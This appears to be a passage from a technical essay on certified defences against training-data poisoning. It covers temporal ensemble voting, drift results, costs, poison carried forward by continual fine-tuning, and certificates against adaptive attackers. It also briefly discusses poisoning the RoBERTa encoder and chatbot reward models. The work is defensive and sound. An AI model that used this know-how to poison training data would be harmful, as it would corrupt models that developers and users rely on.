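One data set cannot show how accurate old models generally remain on newer data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same news headlines as one of several tests of how accuracy changes over time. Models trained on headlines up to 2015 were right on 79.40% of held-out headlines from the same years and 70.42% of later ones. These figures are higher than Wang and Feizi's baseline partly because Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that appear in every year.

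Other kinds of data changed by different amounts.

| Task | Accuracy in the training years | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images | 58.07% | 54.07% |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.78% | 45.94% |
| News category from a headline | 79.40% | 70.42% |
| Hospital readmission from patient records | 73.00% | 61.33% |
| Gender from yearbook photographs | 97.99% | 79.50% |

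The photographs span more than 80 years and the satellite images only 16, so the rows can't be used to compare rates of change. They do suggest that two-year-old models might vote almost as well as new ones on satellite images but not on patient records.

Yao and colleagues also compared training on all past data at once with updating one model period by period, which favours recent data. Updating raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.94% to 50.31%, but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.07% to 44.25%. Neither method is a vote among separate models, but the results are a reason to expect the best n to differ widely between data sets.

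Some data sets have dates too coarse for this defence. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital data gives admission dates only as three-year ranges, which leaves four periods from 2008 to 2019. A vote of four models can withstand at most two poisoned periods, and the oldest model would be about a decade out of date.

A more serious limitation of the headline test is that RoBERTa, the language model that supplied the features, was trained partly on news from the simulated service's future. According to *RoBERTa* (2019), its training data included 63 million English news articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019, a period that overlaps with the test months and extends beyond them. A service running in 2015 could not have used RoBERTa, and the model's training on later news may have helped even the older classifiers with later headlines.

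Like any shared feature extractor, RoBERTa is also outside the certificate's guarantee. Someone who poisoned the news articles it was trained on could affect every vote.

A defender who wants an earliness guarantee can avoid this problem by using an old encoder. If the encoder was trained only on text more than 12 months old, an attack that began within the last 12 months cannot have affected it. The encoder's training data must also have reliable dates. An old encoder doesn't help with a duration guarantee, because a short attack three years ago could have poisoned the encoder and, through it, all the models.

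### Training and prediction costs

Temporal aggregation takes little computation to keep up to date because new data affects only the newest model. The defender trains one model per period and reuses the other k − 1. With a hash, each month's data is spread across every part, so all the models need retraining. For an ensemble covering 24 months of headlines, a monthly update with hashed parts means training on about 65,000 headlines in total, compared with 2,700 for temporal aggregation with n = 1 and 32,000 with n = 12.

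Prediction takes more computation, because every input goes through k models. In the headline test the extra computation was small. RoBERTa processes each headline once, and the 24 linear classifiers then calculate 24 × 41 = 984 weighted sums, which takes very little time compared with running RoBERTa.

When the models don't share an encoder, the time a vote takes depends on their size. Wang and Feizi's timings for hashed ensembles on 50,000 images give some idea of this time, since a vote takes equally long however the defender split the data. Three narrowed networks took 28.9 seconds and nine took 58.9, compared with 14.8 for one full-sized network. Narrowing the networks further saves less and less time, because the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks more slowly than the rest. Processing more images at once helped the largest ensemble most, reducing the time for 16 networks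 by about a third, to 77.9 seconds. Wang and Feizi did not test as many as 24 networks.

### Starting from last month's model

The duration certificate would be void if each month's base model were made by continuing to train the previous month's model on new data, which is how companies often update a model. If March's model started from February's, poison from February could influence the models for March, April and every later month. One poisoned month could then change all the models in the vote.

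The earliness guarantee would still hold if each model inherited from the one before, since a model would still depend only on data up to its own period. An attack that began t months ago can reach only the latest t models. The first model in the chain also has to predate the attack.

Experiments on continual learning, in which one model learns a series of tasks, suggest that the risk of inheritance is real. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five tasks of two classes each. Their attacker could alter the images for one task, for example by blurring them, but could not see the model or the other tasks. The altered images lowered accuracy on classes learned both before and after the attack. When the researchers trained a model on all ten classes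 together, corrupting the same images did not affect the other classes.

Their own defence saves the model before each task, checks afterwards whether its internal activations have changed unusually much, and returns to the saved version if they have. It sets the threshold for an unusual change using an early task that the defender assumes is clean. Unlike a vote, it needs only one model at prediction time. However, it has no certificate, and an attacker who keeps the change below the threshold goes undetected.

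A single, continually updated model also has a theoretical limit on the poisoning it can withstand. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies methods that learn each new task while penalising large changes to the model. Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, in some cases no such method is guaranteed to converge. The defender cannot tell the poison from a genuine change in the world. The paper also gives a defence that is guaranteed to converge if the number of poisoned tasks stays limited however long training continues, even when each attack is unlimited in size.

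When a new task changes the model sharply, Hu and Duan's defence has to determine whether the task is poisoned or is clean and correcting damage from earlier poison. It compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of everything before them, and rejects a task that looks poisoned. Temporal aggregation with n = 1 avoids this problem because each month's model is trained from scratch, so there is no earlier damage to correct.

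A vote of 24 monthly models can withstand poison in a fixed share of the months, up to half. This doesn't contradict Hu and Duan's result, because they want the model's error to approach the lowest possible level as tasks accumulate, whereas a certificate only guarantees that one prediction stays the same, right or wrong.

### Attackers who adapt during training

An attacker who is active for several months can watch how the deployed model responds and adjust the poison. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed certificates against such attackers in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They describe Wang and Feizi's threat model as the closest to their own, except that its attacker poisons a fixed data set all at once.

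The temporal certificates also cover attackers who adapt, because they hold for every training set that differs from the clean one only within the permitted time. Any attacker who reacts to the model during months 20 to 22 still produces one of those training sets.

The argument assumes that the attack doesn't change what honest people contribute later, but in practice it might. Suppose a poisoned spam filter starts hiding a company's newsletter in month 21. Users who never see the newsletter can't mark it as "not spam", so the honest reports in months 23 and 24 change too, even though the attacker stopped in month 22. These indirect changes extend the attack's duration beyond the attacker's own activity, but they don't increase its earliness, because they all come after the attack began.

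Bose and colleagues study a model that updates itself after every data point. If θ is the model's current state and z the next point, the new state is θ′ = F(θ, z). Each incoming point is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. The attacker sees the model's whole history before choosing what a poisoned point contains, and the only restriction is on the point's size.

Their certificate is an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average success, ℓ(θ), which could be the model's error. For any function λ of the model's state, the average cannot exceed

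max over θ and z of [ E λ(θ′) + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) ]

where z is the attacker's choice of poisoned point and E is the average over whether the next point is poisoned and over the clean data. The reason is that, over many updates, λ(θ′) at one step is λ(θ) at the next, so these terms cancel except at the two ends. What remains is the average of ℓ(θ), and an average cannot be larger than the maximum. The difficulty is in finding a λ that makes the limit tight.

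Suppose a system estimates an average rating, and every honest rating is 0. Each new rating moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards it, 5% of ratings are poisoned, and the attacker can submit anything from −1 to 1. An attacker who always submits 1 causes a long-run average squared error of 0.0050. Choosing λ(θ) = 7.5θ² turns the expression in brackets into

−0.425θ² + 0.0675θz + 0.00375z²

Its maximum is about 0.0064, at z = 1 and θ = 0.079 or at z = −1 and θ = −0.079. No attacker can exceed this value on average, even by watching the estimate and reacting to it. In this example, adapting can therefore increase the damage by at most about 29%.

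Bose and colleagues use such limits to choose a learning algorithm's settings. For image classification, they picked the learning rate and regularisation using pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then tested the settings on 1 and 7. They also tested linear classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The strongest of three attacks always did less damage than the certified limit, which is consistent with the certificates but doesn't show how close they are to the true worst case.

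The method of Bose and colleagues suits defence against continuous attacks. If 5% of a service's users are malicious for years, the attack lasts longer than temporal aggregation could certify against, but their method can still bound the average damage. If an attacker instead floods one month with poison, the poisoned share far exceeds 5% and their assumption fails, while temporal aggregation loses only n votes. Their certificate also does not guarantee any individual prediction.

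So far, the proofs cover estimating averages and training linear classifiers. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary for general readers, proposes using the framework to protect the reward models that help train chatbots. The supporting experiment used a linear reward model on features from BERT, an older language model, to predict how helpful or correct people would rate an answer. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks that learn from human feedback to future work.
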